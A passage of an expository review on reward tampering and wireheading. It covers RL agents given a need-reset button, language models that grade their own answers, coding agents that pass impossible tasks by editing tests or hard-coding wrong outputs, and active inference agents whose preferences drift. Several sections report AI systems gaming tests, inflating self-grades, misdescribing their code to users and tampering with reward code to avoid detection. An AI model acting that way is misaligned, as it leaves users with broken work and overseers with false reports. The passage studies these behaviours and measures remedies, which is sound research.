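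MiniGrid also has an action called "done", which does nothing in these two puzzles. In some runs, Metoyer turned it into a button that sets all three needs to zero. Pressing it on the first step earns the full 0.75. As the needs grow back, the agent loses as much reward as it regains with its next press. Its total relief therefore never exceeds 0.75, however often it presses the button.

The agent learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm. PPO runs the current policy, compares the result of each action with the predicted result, and makes actions that did better than predicted somewhat more likely. Each run lasted 2 million steps. Metoyer counted a run as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90 percent of episodes near the end of training.

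With the button, 2 of 80 runs solved DoorKey, compared with 71 of 80 runs without it from the same random seeds. In KeyCorridor, none of the 20 runs with the button solved the task, and all 20 without it did.

The 80 DoorKey runs cover four settings. Needs grow by either 1/160 or 1/40 per step, and advantage normalization, which rescales the learning signal within each small batch of experience, is either on or off. In every setting, far fewer runs solved the puzzle with the button than without it. The gap was smallest at the faster growth rate with normalization on, where 1 of 20 runs solved the puzzle with the button and 11 of 20 without it.

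Metoyer also trained agents on the task reward alone. With normalization on, 11 of 20 runs solved DoorKey. Adding needs that grew by 1/160 a step raised this to 20 of 20, but adding the button as well cut it to 1 of 20. Needs that the agent could relieve with a button were therefore worse than no needs at all. Metoyer claims this only for DoorKey with normalization on. With it off, PPO never learned the puzzle from the task reward alone, so the button could not lower the success rate below that baseline.

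### Solving the puzzle was worth more

Pressing the button did not earn more reward than solving the puzzle, so a higher reward does not explain these failures. An agent that fails to solve the puzzle gets no task reward, so its return is at most 0.75. To look for solutions that earn more than that, Metoyer used a search program to find the shortest solution for each of 200 layouts of each puzzle, then replayed each solution with the needs switched on and measured its return.

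At the growth rates used in the button runs, an agent that pressed at the start, took the shortest route and sometimes pressed again just before the goal earned at least 1.462 after discounting. The longest of the shortest DoorKey routes took 26 steps, which gives a task reward of 0.96, or about 0.75 after discounting. The first press adds another 0.75, less a little for the needs growing back, which roughly accounts for the 1.462.

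Without the button, the shortest route also beat the ceiling on every layout, except at DoorKey's fastest growth rate, 1/20, where it earned 0.75 or less on 35 of the 200 layouts. On those 35, the agent could still beat the ceiling by dropping the key once and picking it up again at a good moment. No run with the button used this rate.

When a button is available, the best policy presses it only once or twice and still solves the puzzle. On a smaller grid, where Metoyer could compute the best policy exactly, the best route with the button scored only 0.012 more than the best route without it at the slower growth rate, and 0.048 more at the faster one. PPO lost a task reward of nearly 1 because of the button, which would have added a few hundredths at most.

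Metoyer made the comparison with the 200 layouts after the experiments finished. The comparison also assumes that the agent can see the whole grid, and Metoyer does not work out the best policy for an agent with a limited view. But the limited view can't be the main explanation, because agents without the button solved the same puzzles with the same limited view.

### What the agents did with the button

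Metoyer's agents mostly wandered, unlike the rats in the brain-stimulation experiments, which pressed their lever continually. Entropy is one measure of how random a policy is, and with seven actions it reaches its maximum of 1.946 when every action is equally likely. In the four DoorKey settings, the median entropy was between 1.84 and 1.94 with the button and between 0.07 and 1.14 without it.

An agent that chose at random would press the button on about 14 percent of steps. When the needs grew slowly, the trained agents pressed it less often, on 6.1 percent of steps with normalization and 9.6 percent without. When the needs grew faster, they pressed it more often, on 27.0 percent of steps with normalization and 18.9 percent without. They picked up the key in 73 to 92 percent of episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17 percent, and most episodes ran nearly to the time limit. Their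 needs stayed low throughout, with the drive averaging between 0.018 and 0.043, compared with 0.75 at the start.

Metoyer therefore thinks it is safer to say that PPO failed to learn the task and adjusted its pressing to the growth rate than that it learned to tamper. The training logs support this. All but one of the 80 button runs reached the goal at least once, half of them within about 27,000 steps. Of the 77 that reached it but failed in the end, only 7 had partly learned the task before getting worse. The others seem to have reached the goal by luck and never learned to repeat it.

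Metoyer offers an explanation but did not test it. An agent that acts at random presses the button about 91 times in a 640-step episode, which is enough to keep its needs low and collect most of the 0.75. After that, the agent can learn little from its needs except when to press. The many small rewards for pressing may also obscure the rare reward for reaching the goal, especially when normalization rescales them together.

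The small bonus that PPO gives the agent for keeping its policy random may also be a factor. Metoyer used the same bonus in every run, but it might matter more than usual when the agent has little left to gain from relieving its needs. Metoyer calls the bonus the most important untested setting.

Even without a button, some agents in DoorKey went wrong by picking up the key again and again, which Metoyer calls farming. With normalization on, none of 20 runs ended in farming when the needs grew by 1/160 a step, but 9 of 20 did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. Farming kept the need to grasp low while the other two needs rose almost to their maximum. At a growth rate of 1/20, farming agents lost between 1.27 and 1.54 in drive reward per episode, so they were failing even by the measure they were trained on.

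The ceiling did limit what agents could gain by repeating the same behavior. When Metoyer replaced the needs with a fixed bonus for each event, agents in all 20 runs collected it repeatedly, with about 297 pick-ups and a return of 77 per episode. No agent with the button did anything extreme. The bounded reward made the agents useless rather than dangerous, which is a problem for the engineer but not quite the one that worried supporters of bounded goals. Still, their argument is about the best policy, which PPO did not find.

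### Putting a price on the button

Metoyer then charged the agent for each press, using DoorKey with normalization on and a growth rate of 1/160.

| Cost per press | Runs solved, of 20 | Presses per 100 steps (median) | Steps per episode (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.1 | 635 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.3 | 627 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0 | 35 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.0 | 22 |

With a penalty of 0.1, the first press still brings in 0.65 at once. But an agent that later uses the key and the door will get most of that relief anyway, so the press adds very little. In the exact calculation on the small grid, the best policy stopped pressing once the penalty passed 0.0114. PPO's behaviour changed somewhere between 0.01 and 0.1, which is consistent with that threshold, although Metoyer tried no penalties in between and the small grid left out the need to explore.

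A button with a small penalty of 0.1 still slowed the agents' learning. Their average success over the whole of training was 0.60, compared with 0.90 without a button.

### Failed predictions and other limits

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each of the last four rounds of experiments and reported all of them. Of 23 hypotheses, 9 were not supported.

Metoyer expected a penalty of 0.1 to be too low, with agents still pressing the button in 17 of 20 runs and solving the puzzle in only 3. Instead, they pressed it at least once per episode in 7 runs and solved the puzzle in all 20, which is good news for designers. Metoyer also expected farming in KeyCorridor, but it appeared there only temporarily during training.

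Two explanations of why some agents farm also failed. Metoyer's formula for how tempting farming should be did not predict which agents would farm. The second explanation was that agents get into the habit of farming before they find the goal. To test this, Metoyer started some agents in the goal room early in training, and 10 of 20 still became farmers, compared with 9 of 20 without this help.

These failures make the rest of the paper easier to trust, but they don't show that its results apply more widely. It is a preprint that tests one algorithm on two small puzzles, almost always with the same settings. The button was available at every step, which won't be true of every real system. Because of a fault, the program that detects door events missed all of them in the first episode of each of the 16 copies of the puzzle that ran in parallel, and nobody knows how much this affected training.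 Metoyer recorded digital fingerprints of the later prediction files, but outsiders can't confirm when they were made. All the runs took about 16 hours on one computer, so others could repeat them without much computing.

### If the button moved the target

Metoyer's button changes the need and leaves the set-point at zero, which is like overwriting the thermostat's stored reading. Metoyer did not let the agents change their set-points, so the comparison that follows is an inference from the formulas, not an experimental result.

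Suppose the button instead moved each set-point to the current level of its need. Pressing it at the start would lower the drive from 0.75 to zero, just as pressing the button that relieves the needs does. With either button, the needs then grow by g per step, so if the agent does nothing to relieve them, each is k × g away from its set-point after k steps.

The difference appears when the needs reach 1 and can't grow further, which takes 80 steps from the starting level of 0.5 at a growth rate of 1/160. An agent with the reset button has to keep pressing, or its drive will climb to 3. An agent that moves all three set-points to 1 at this moment never has to press again, because its needs stay at 1 and its drive stays at zero for as long as it leaves the puzzle alone.

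Actually relieving a need would now count as an error. Picking up the key takes the need to grasp from 1 to 0, which is 1 away from its new set-point, so the agent loses 1. It loses another 1 when it opens the door. The needs grow back only a little on a short walk to the goal, so the agent recovers little of this loss, and the task reward is less than 1. If the agent can't move its set-points again, it does better to stand still. It could wait for its needs to grow back before finishing the puzzle, but that takes up to 160 steps, and discounting over 160 steps cuts the task reward to a fifth.

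Metoyer found that solving the puzzle always beats not solving it. This would no longer be true for an agent that had moved its set-points to 1. A learner that wanders for 600 steps could easily get into this position, though an ideal agent never would, because it would do better to solve the puzzle first. Moving the set-points at the start would do less harm, since no need could then be more than 0.5 away from its set-point, and the task reward would usually outweigh the loss.

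A one-sided target, which counts a need as an error only when it is above its set-point, would also do less harm. Picking up the key would then bring neither reward nor penalty. The needs would stop guiding the agent, but the task reward would still be worth pursuing.

It is hard to guess how PPO would learn with this button. The agent would stop getting small rewards for pressing once the needs reached 1, which might make the goal easier to notice. But it would lose reward for touching the key or the door.

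A penalty for each press would probably also work less well against an agent that changes its set-points. An agent that resets its needs every ten steps for 600 steps is penalized 60 times, which adds up to 6 if each penalty is 0.1. An agent that moves its set-points to 1 loses only 0.1, because it presses once. To discourage a lasting change, a designer might have to keep applying the penalty for as long as a set-point differs from its original value.

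### Which target scores the step?

Keramati and Gutkin assume that the set-point stays fixed. They suggest that a set-point that adapts to experience might help explain drug addiction and obesity, and *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) mentions a version in which the body controls its set-point over time. But reward is the difference between two drives, so if the set-point moves during a step, the modeller has to choose which set-point to use for each drive, and that choice determines whether there is still a ceiling.

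One rule measures the drive before a step against the old target and the drive after it against the new one. When the thermostat in the 12-degree room lowers its target from 20 to 12, it receives a reward of 8 − 0 = 8. The drive at the end of one step is also the drive at the start of the next, so the rewards still add up to the first drive minus the last. The thermostat can never receive more than 8 in total, however often it changes its target, but it can get all 8 on the first step without heating the room.

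Keramati and Gutkin's link between reward and stability still holds under this rule, since the agent that stays closest to its target gets the most reward. But the link no longer serves its purpose, because the easiest way to stay close is to keep the target wherever the body is.

A designer might prefer to measure both drives by the new target. Lowering the target then earns nothing by itself, since the drive is 0 both before and after. But this rule removes the limit on total reward, because the thermostat can make any change count as progress by picking a target to suit it. The thermostat can set its target to 20 and heat the room from 12 to 20, which earns 8. It can then set its target to 12 and open the windows until the room cools to 12, which earns another 8. The room is as cold as it was at the start, but the thermostat has earned 16 and can begin again.

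Measuring both drives by the old target only delays this by one step, because the thermostat can change its target first and the room afterwards. A realistic agent scores every step by the target it started with, so the ceiling still holds and the agent earns nothing by moving the target.

Keramati and Gutkin's own model has a similar gap. To explain overeating, they give very tasty food a bonus T on top of the relief it brings. They show that when the drive is the squared deviation from the set-point, a bonus of T for a meal of size K has the same effect as raising the set-point by T / (2K). As expected, their simulated animals settle above their original set-point when they eat this food.

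If hunger between meals is still measured against the original set-point, though, the animal is using two targets. Suppose it eats a meal and then burns it off. Its body is back where it started, so the ordinary rewards and losses cancel, but it keeps the bonus T. It can repeat this with every meal, so the total has no limit.

Keramati and Gutkin also show that the bonus has the same effect as underestimating the body's state by T / (2K). An observer who saw only how much the animal ate couldn't tell whether its target had risen or it was underestimating its body's state.

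### The limits of survival stay where they are

An animal that moved its hunger set-point to the edge of starvation would still starve. This suggests that creatures with bodies can't move their set-points very far. Some researchers want to give machines similar limits. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) argues that set-points are not arbitrary, because an agent depends on them to stay alive and working.

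Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, define death for both animals and machines as a terminal state, one that the agent can't leave whatever it does. The agent's integrity is its ability to avoid such states with the sensors, motors and policy it has. Neither definition mentions a set-point, so an agent can't improve its integrity just by moving one.

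The agent may still fail to protect itself. In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, 100,000 agents started 30 units from their set-point and learned by trial and error for 1,500 steps. None went further than 61 units away. The agents avoided extreme states without first experiencing them, because they lost reward with every step away from the set-point and gained it with every step back. But if an agent moved its set-point next to a lethal limit, the same learning process would lead it there.

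A capped reward also wouldn't give the agent a reason to care about dying. Once it has moved its target to its present state, it can get no more relief. If it then starves with its drive still at zero, it loses no reward. It needs some other reason to stay alive, such as a task it still wants to finish. Christov-Moore and colleagues propose empowerment, roughly the amount of influence an agent has over its future. A dead agent has none, and a hungry agent doesn't gain any by moving its target, though it might if it could also edit its measure of empowerment.

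*Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) gives a machine internal variables for things like energy and heat, and penalizes it when they leave their preferred ranges. The penalty is meant to stop success at a task from making up for serious internal trouble. This could work well if the designers fix the ranges according to what the hardware can tolerate. If the machine can widen the ranges itself, the penalty will disappear and the hardware will still overheat.

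Metoyer's agents had no such limits. An agent whose need was at its maximum could still walk and pick up keys, so it could stay in that state forever. Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest simulations in which low energy blurs an agent's sensors or weakens its motors. An agent that learned to accept low energy would then get worse at everything else it wanted to do. But most bodies can survive for a long time at some distance from their ideal state, so physical limits would rule out the most extreme targets and still allow many poor ones.

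The limits help least when the need belongs to someone else. Christov-Moore and colleagues describe experiments in which agents looked after a partner only when the partner's deviations counted towards their own drive. Seeing the partner's condition was not enough. If such an agent could change the set-point for its partner's hunger, it could remove its own discomfort without giving up any food, and the partner would starve.

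## Language models that grade themselves or loosen the test

Developers increasingly train language models using the models' own judgements of their answers. In the Constitutional AI method, for example, the model criticises its own answers, and the criticisms help to produce new training data. If the model's grade also sets its reward, the model has something like Metoyer's reset button, because it can give any answer a high grade.

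### When the grade is the reward

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, give a condition under which writing the high number beats doing the task. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. One action always brings a reward of 1 and is available in every situation, while a step of honest work brings at most r on average, with r below 1. An agent that takes the sure reward at every step collects 1 / (1 − γ) in total, where γ is again the discount factor. An agent that works honestly for one step and then does whatever pays best collects at most r + γ / (1 − γ). The difference is at least

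1 / (1 − γ) − γ / (1 − γ) − r = 1 − r

If honest work earns 0.2, the model gives up at least 0.8 by doing it, however much it cares about later rewards.

The sure reward works like "return 1" for the hedonistic chess program. But the reward must be certain, because inflating a grade might not be worthwhile if it sometimes failed, or if someone would notice and take the option away. The model could still write good answers. It gets the same reward for grading its summary 1 whether the summary is excellent or nonsense, so the reward gives it no reason to prefer either.

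Africa and Ting tested the prediction on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models had to decide whether a film review was positive, do single-digit arithmetic, or summarise a news article in one sentence. Africa and Ting scored each answer with an outside measure. For summaries they used ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference version.

Each run lasted 500 rounds. In the control arm, the outside score was the reward and the models did not grade themselves. In the "honest" arm, they graded themselves but the outside score was still the reward. In the self-grade arm, their own grade was the reward. The last two arms used the same prompts, so a difference between them should come from whether the models' own grade was the reward.

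When Llama wrote summaries in the self-grade arm, its reward climbed to about 0.95 while its outside score stayed near 0.05. In the control arm, both were about 0.20. Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average outside score, reached about 0.92 on summaries in the self-grade arm and about 0.55 in the honest arm. On film reviews, it was about 0.20 when self-grades were the reward and close to zero or negative when they weren't. Models that inflated their grades didn't always give up on the task, since Mistral did so and still scored 0.75 on arithmetic.

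The 0.55 in the honest arm is hard to interpret. Even a good summary can share little wording with the reference, so a model that gave a decent summary 0.75 would count as inflating its grade by half a point or more. The difference between the two arms is better evidence, and so is Llama's low outside score. That low score may simply result from the training algorithm, which strengthens the answer and the grade together, so a high grade reinforces whatever summary came before it.

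Africa and Ting call this wireheading, by which they mean manipulating the measurement of success instead of getting better at the task. But a model may give a poor summary a grade of 1 because it misjudges the summary, because it has come to count poor summaries as good, or because it writes "1" out of habit without judging anything. Only in the second case has the model lowered its standard, and we can't tell from the grades alone which case we are seeing.

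### Coding agents and the tests they have to pass

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run programs. Its user typically gives it a specification, which describes what the program should do, and tests, which run the program and compare its output with expected values. The agent can often edit the tests as easily as the program.

*The AI Scientist* (2024) describes an early case, in a system from the company Sakana AI that uses language models to propose machine-learning experiments, run them and write them up. When experiments ran over their time limit, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A time limit is a one-sided target, and extending it removes the error in the same way as setting the thermostat to 12. The paper gives no count of how often this happened. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues,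 2026) collects 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, most of them first-hand, but these can't show how common such behaviour is either.

Also in 2024, Denison and colleagues published *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a study of language models trained in simple environments with loopholes. According to *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), these models went on to exploit loopholes in more complex environments. Sometimes they changed both their reward function and their training code to get more reward and avoid detection. This is reward tampering in the strict sense, although it happened under conditions the researchers had constructed.

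To measure how often ordinary models cheat, Zhong and colleagues took tasks from two existing collections and changed the tests so that no program could both follow the specification and pass. In some tasks they made one expected value wrong, and in others they added a check that contradicted an existing one. They instructed agents to stop and explain any faulty test, so an agent that passed had broken the rules.

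GPT-5, the most capable model tested, passed 76 percent of the wrong-value tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in large software projects, and 54 percent of the contradictory ones. It passed only 2.9 percent of the short programming problems with a wrong value. The Claude models mostly passed by editing the tests. OpenAI's models often left the tests alone and changed the program to give the wrong answer the test required.

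These rates are somewhat uncertain. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) excludes 54 of 348 wrong-value tasks and 66 of 348 contradictory ones from the SWE-bench set because the benchmark's own changes had broken the test file, for example by stopping it from compiling. An agent might have an innocent reason to edit a broken test file.

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, wrote 20 simpler impossible tasks and gave them to newer models. They told each model to follow the specification and not to modify the test file, and said they would accept the task when all tests passed. Each model attempted the tasks six times, under different kinds of pressure and with or without a warning that a human would review its changes.

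| Model | Cheated, of 120 | Edited the tests | Clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 9 | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 18 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 0 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 0 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 | 0 |

The last column counts only episodes with cheating. Agents edited the tests in 27 of the 467 cheating episodes. In the other 440, they changed their own program to satisfy the faulty test.

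Impossible tasks show what an agent does when it has no honest way to pass, so they are weak evidence about everyday work. Violations seem much rarer on ordinary tasks. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports rule violations on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, in 10 of 78 apparent passes by GPT-5.6 Sol, 3 of 67 by Claude Opus 5 and 0 of 68 by GPT-6 Astra. With only 68 apparent passes, Astra's true rate could still be as high as about 5 percent.

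Even occasional cheating can spoil a measurement. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run on the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using a strategy that the task forbids. It estimated the length of task, in human working time, that the model could complete half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours with cheating counted as success. METR considers neither figure robust. Its post gives no cheating rate, and OpenAI had to approve the text before publication. OpenAI's system card also acknowledges instances of cheating, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026).

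### Changing someone else's target

When a coding agent edits a test so that its code passes, the user's goal stays the same. The code falls as far short of that goal as before, but the user now sees passed tests. From the user's side, the edit is more like warming a thermostat's sensor, which makes the room seem warmer than it is, than lowering the set-point, which changes the target.

An agent that edits the test has not lowered a standard of its own. If it aims to make the tests pass, it keeps that aim and changes a file to achieve it, much as the chess program could keep its goal and tamper with the chessboard. If it aims to meet the specification, editing the test brings it no closer.

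The difference matters for safety, because an agent that protects its own goal from edits may still edit other people's goals. It also matters for judging the agent, because people can often lower their own standards without asking anyone but need another person's agreement to change that person's standards. The AI Scientist could reasonably have asked for more time. The user is also likely to end up with a false belief unless the agent reports what it did.

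Editing a test can be the right choice. In an experiment in *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), agents first repaired tests that were out of date. The program was correct and the agents couldn't change it, so they had to change the tests. They kept notes for later sessions, often recording a rule such as "when a test disagrees, update the test".

The researchers then loaded these notes into new sessions where the test was right and the program was wrong. In one case, a permission check gave administrator rights to users with an unknown role. Across five Claude models, agents with notes altered the test to hide this fault in 33 of 60 episodes, compared with none of 15 without notes. On the contradictory ImpossibleBench tasks, notes from ten repair sessions raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29 to 74 percent, but Claude Fable 5's only from 18 to 19 percent.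 Liang and colleagues counted runs that reached the 300-message limit as honest, so the true rates may be higher.

These notes are the closest example in the coding experiments of an agent setting its own standard, since the agent wrote the rule and later worked by it. But the agent wrote a sensible rule and then applied it too widely; it didn't write the rule to escape a task it was failing.

### Habit, misreading or aiming at the score

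There are at least three possible explanations for the cheating. One is that training rewarded the shortcut. According to *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), developers train coding models largely by rewarding them when their work passes a set of tests. If a model passes by exploiting the tests, the shortcut may become a habit and carry over to other tasks. A second explanation is that the agent misreads the task and takes the tests to be the final word on what the user wants. A third is that it aims at the score itself, regardless of what the user wants. Training on weak tests could also give a model that aim, though Turner and his critics disagree about whether trained models acquire such aims at all.

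Two models judged whether Ozer and Nti's agents noticed that the test contradicted the specification. The judges were Grok 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the tested agents. They agreed that the agent's reasoning recognised the conflict in 454 of the 467 cheating episodes. But an agent can notice the conflict and still misjudge which should take priority. One DeepSeek agent, for example, called the tests "the source of truth".

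Ozer and Nti then added a short instruction to follow the specification over any test that contradicted it, leave that test failing, and report the conflict. None of the seven models cheated in any of the 280 episodes with this instruction. Without it, five of the seven had cheated, in 88 percent of their matching episodes.

This is good evidence that unclear instructions caused most of the cheating on these small tasks. It doesn't rule out that the agents were aiming at the score, because the statement also called reporting a conflict "an acceptable outcome", which gave them an honest way to get their work accepted.

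In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 that hadn't read this. This result has the same ambiguity, since the agents could have cheated either to score well or because they took the sentence to mean that their user would accept such code.

Another of Vaid's experiments is harder to explain as misreading. The agents could see a record in which a teammate's cheat was marked as accepted, and some also saw a note saying that the test was faulty. The note should have stopped any agent that cheated only because it trusted the test. It reduced cheating from 86 to 44 percent for GPT-4.1, but only from 95 to 81 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna.

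An agent's report to its user is another clue to whether it misread what the user wanted. If it thinks the user wants the tests to pass by any means, it has no reason to hide how it passed them. Kimi K3 usually explained the conflict and asked for a corrected test, which fits an honest misreading. Gemini 3.6 Flash recognised the conflict but didn't mention it or misdescribed its code in 98 of 120 episodes. That fits less well, although the silence might be a habit from training. Asking the models about their intentions would tell us little, because GPT-5.6 Sol turned down the shortcut in all 200 hypothetical dilemmas that Ozer and Nti gave it, then cheated in 86 percent of the real tasks.

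GPT-5 cheated 54 percent of the time on ImpossibleBench, partly because it had no way to stop. Its instructions told it to stop if a test was wrong, but the set-up kept it going for a fixed number of turns while the software reported failed tests. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end the run by calling for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 9 percent. Calling for a human didn't pass the tests, so an agent aiming only to pass them would not have done it.

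A better experiment would separate what the user wants from what earns the score. Researchers could tell the agent that the specification comes first, but that only passing the visible tests will count as success. An agent that had misread the task would then follow the specification, while one seeking a high score would keep cheating. In another version, researchers could keep the original instructions but announce that hidden tests, written from the specification, will decide the score. An agent seeking a high score would then have a reason to stop cheating, but one acting out of habit might continue.

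Researchers have to watch the behaviour develop to find out whether training causes it. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) sets out a suitable design. Four open models train on 1,461 programming tasks with a grader they can fool, while a strict grader checks their work without affecting the reward. If the pass rate rises faster with the weak grader than with the strict one, the models are learning to fool the weak grader. A comparison group rewarded by the strict grader would strengthen the evidence.

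*SpecBench* (2026) measures reward hacking by the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests, and finds that this gap grows by 28 percentage points with each tenfold increase in program size. But larger programs also leave more room for unintentional mistakes, so the gap alone is not enough to show reward hacking.

### Remedies with measured effects

Several changes to the agents' instructions or surroundings reduced cheating on impossible tasks:

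| Change | Agents | Cheating without it | Cheating with it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions, short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Option to stop and call a human | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Option to stop and call a human | o3 | 49% | 12% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Statement that the specification comes first | Five models that had cheated | 88% | 0% | Ozer and Nti |
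| Notice that a human reviews changes | Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% | Ozer and Nti |
| Notice that a human reviews changes | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% | Ozer and Nti |
| Notice that a human reviews changes | Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% | Ozer and Nti |
| Warning from an honest teammate | Agents in teams | 76% | 15% | Vaid |

Clear instructions helped most on small tasks. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated in 66 percent of cases with looser instructions and still in 54 percent with strict ones. The option to call a human made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1 than to the OpenAI models. The notice about human review had mixed effects. In the five models that Ozer and Nti originally planned to test, its overall effect was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

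Zhong and colleagues found that locking the test file stopped agents from editing it and preserved honest performance, but agents could still write programs that gave the wrong answers the tests expected. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, a lock would have blocked only the 27 episodes in which agents edited the file. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero on ImpossibleBench, but it also made agents worse at the original, solvable tasks. Ozer and Nti suggest checking finished work against hidden tests based on the specification, though they didn't try this.

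Rejecting a cheat is not enough to stop other agents who see it from cheating too. Vaid had an AI reviewer check submissions. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the shared record went on to cheat.

The remedy supported by measurements is to keep a model's grade of itself out of its reward. Africa and Ting warn that this may not be enough for more capable models, which might inflate their grades to influence whether people deploy them. METR says it may worry more if future models misbehave much less often in its tests, because they could have learned to avoid detection.

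## Agents whose targets are predictions

A thermostat set to 20 degrees could predict that the room will still be at 12 tomorrow without changing its set-point, because it would store the prediction and the target separately. Active inference, a theory of brains and behaviour associated mainly with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, describes predictions and targets in the same terms. An active inference agent acts to make its observations unsurprising, and its goals are observations that it expects to make. If the agent also learns from experience what to expect, the same update can lower both its expectations and its goals.

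### Surprise as the error

Surprise in this theory is a number, not a feeling. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, define it as minus the logarithm of an observation's probability:

surprise = −log P(observation)

With natural logarithms, an observation the agent considers certain has a surprise of 0. A probability of 1 in 10 gives 2.30, and 1 in 100 gives 4.61.

To compute this exactly, the agent would have to consider every hidden state of the world that could have produced the observation, which is usually impractical. It works instead with a quantity called free energy:

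free energy = surprise + the gap between the agent's beliefs and the best beliefs it could form from the observation

Free energy is never smaller than surprise. The agent can shrink the gap between them by perceiving better, and it can lower surprise by acting to get different observations.

Planning works backwards from success. As *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) explains, the agent assumes that it has achieved its goals and asks which actions would most probably have led there. In practice it gives each plan a score, the expected free energy, and picks the plan with the lowest one. The score is roughly

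average surprise of the plan's outcomes − information the agent expects to gain

The agent needs two sets of probabilities for this. One is a forecast of what it will observe if it follows the plan. The other, called prior preferences in the literature, sets how probable each observation should be, and the agent uses it to measure the surprise.

Suppose an agent in our cold room can observe only "warm" or "cold", and its preferences give them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. It correctly forecasts that the room will stay cold unless it runs the heater. If it does nothing, its surprise will be 2.30 at every observation. Heating the room lowers this to 0.11, so the agent runs the heater. So far, it is an ordinary regulator described in different terms. Sajid and colleagues note that one could read a reward function as the logarithm of a preference, or the other way round.

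### How experience can move the target

Now suppose the preferences come from counts, 9 for warm and 1 for cold, as if the agent had already made ten observations. The probability of each observation is its count divided by the total, and the agent adds 1 to the matching count after each new observation. Then the heater breaks and the room stays cold.

| Cold observations | Count for warm | Count for cold | Surprise of cold | Surprise of warm |
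|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 9 | 11 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 90 | 9 | 91 | 0.09 | 2.41 |

The room has not changed, but the agent's error has almost disappeared. The two counts are equal after eight cold observations, and from the ninth onwards the agent prefers the cold. The agent has moved a two-sided set-point, so it will resist help. If somebody repairs the heater after ninety observations, for example, the agent has a reason to leave it off.

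The update rule moves this agent's target as a side effect of recording what happened. The agent never chooses to change anything or compares the old target with the new one, whereas the chess program had to type a command to change its goal.

An agent that foresaw the effect could exploit it. If the counts stay at 9 and 1, ninety cold observations add up to a surprise of 207, and ninety warm ones to 9.5. If each observation changes the counts before the next one, the totals are 28 and 2.4. Suppose the heater works but running it adds a penalty in the same units, and the agent must choose warm or cold for the whole period. With fixed counts, it should accept a penalty of up to 2.20 per observation for warmth. If it judges the future by its future target, as the hedonistic chess program does, it scores each observation by the counts it will have by then and should accept no more than 0.29.

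The size of the counts matters as well as their ratio. Counts of 900 and 100 give the same surprises at the start, but after ninety cold observations the surprise of cold has fallen only to 1.75. By using larger counts, a designer can make a target as slow to change as they like, though enough cold observations will eventually move it.

### Why not sit in a dark room?

The best-known objection to the theory, which doesn't involve learned preferences, is that animals that act to avoid surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there. Hunger wouldn't obviously drive them out, because predicting hunger is different from being moved by it. Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, borrow the philosopher Colin Klein's point that a person lying in the dark could predict that they will get hungrier and then die.

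Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, discuss the objection as a three-way conversation. Friston replies that surprise always depends on a model, and the model includes the animal's body and brain as evolution shaped them. A dark room has little variety, but it surprises a creature built to expect light, food and company, so the creature will leave. The dark doesn't surprise animals that live in caves. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) makes the same comparison between humans and bats.

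Thornton still objects that if any set of expectations is allowed, almost any behaviour counts as reducing surprise. He imagines camera robots that film a football match and try to minimise surprise. One judges each pixel by the statistics of the image itself, so it doesn't react to a pink blob. Another judges by what normally happens at football matches, recognises the blob as an elephant on the pitch, and flees. Friston answers that natural selection narrows the range of expectations, because creatures with the wrong ones die out. He accepts that this argument is circular, as "the fittest survive" is, but thinks the circularity is harmless.

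*The Problems with Prediction* (2017) describes the dark-room problem as a cluster of related concerns, and two of them are easy to confuse. An agent might keep its expectations and look for an undemanding place that meets them, or it might stay where it is and change what it expects. In the cold house, the agent could walk into a warm cupboard. Its counts would still favour warmth, so it would come out if the cupboard got cold. Moving to the cupboard may be useless to the people in the house, but it leaves the agent's target unchanged, while sitting in the cold until it expects cold changes the target.

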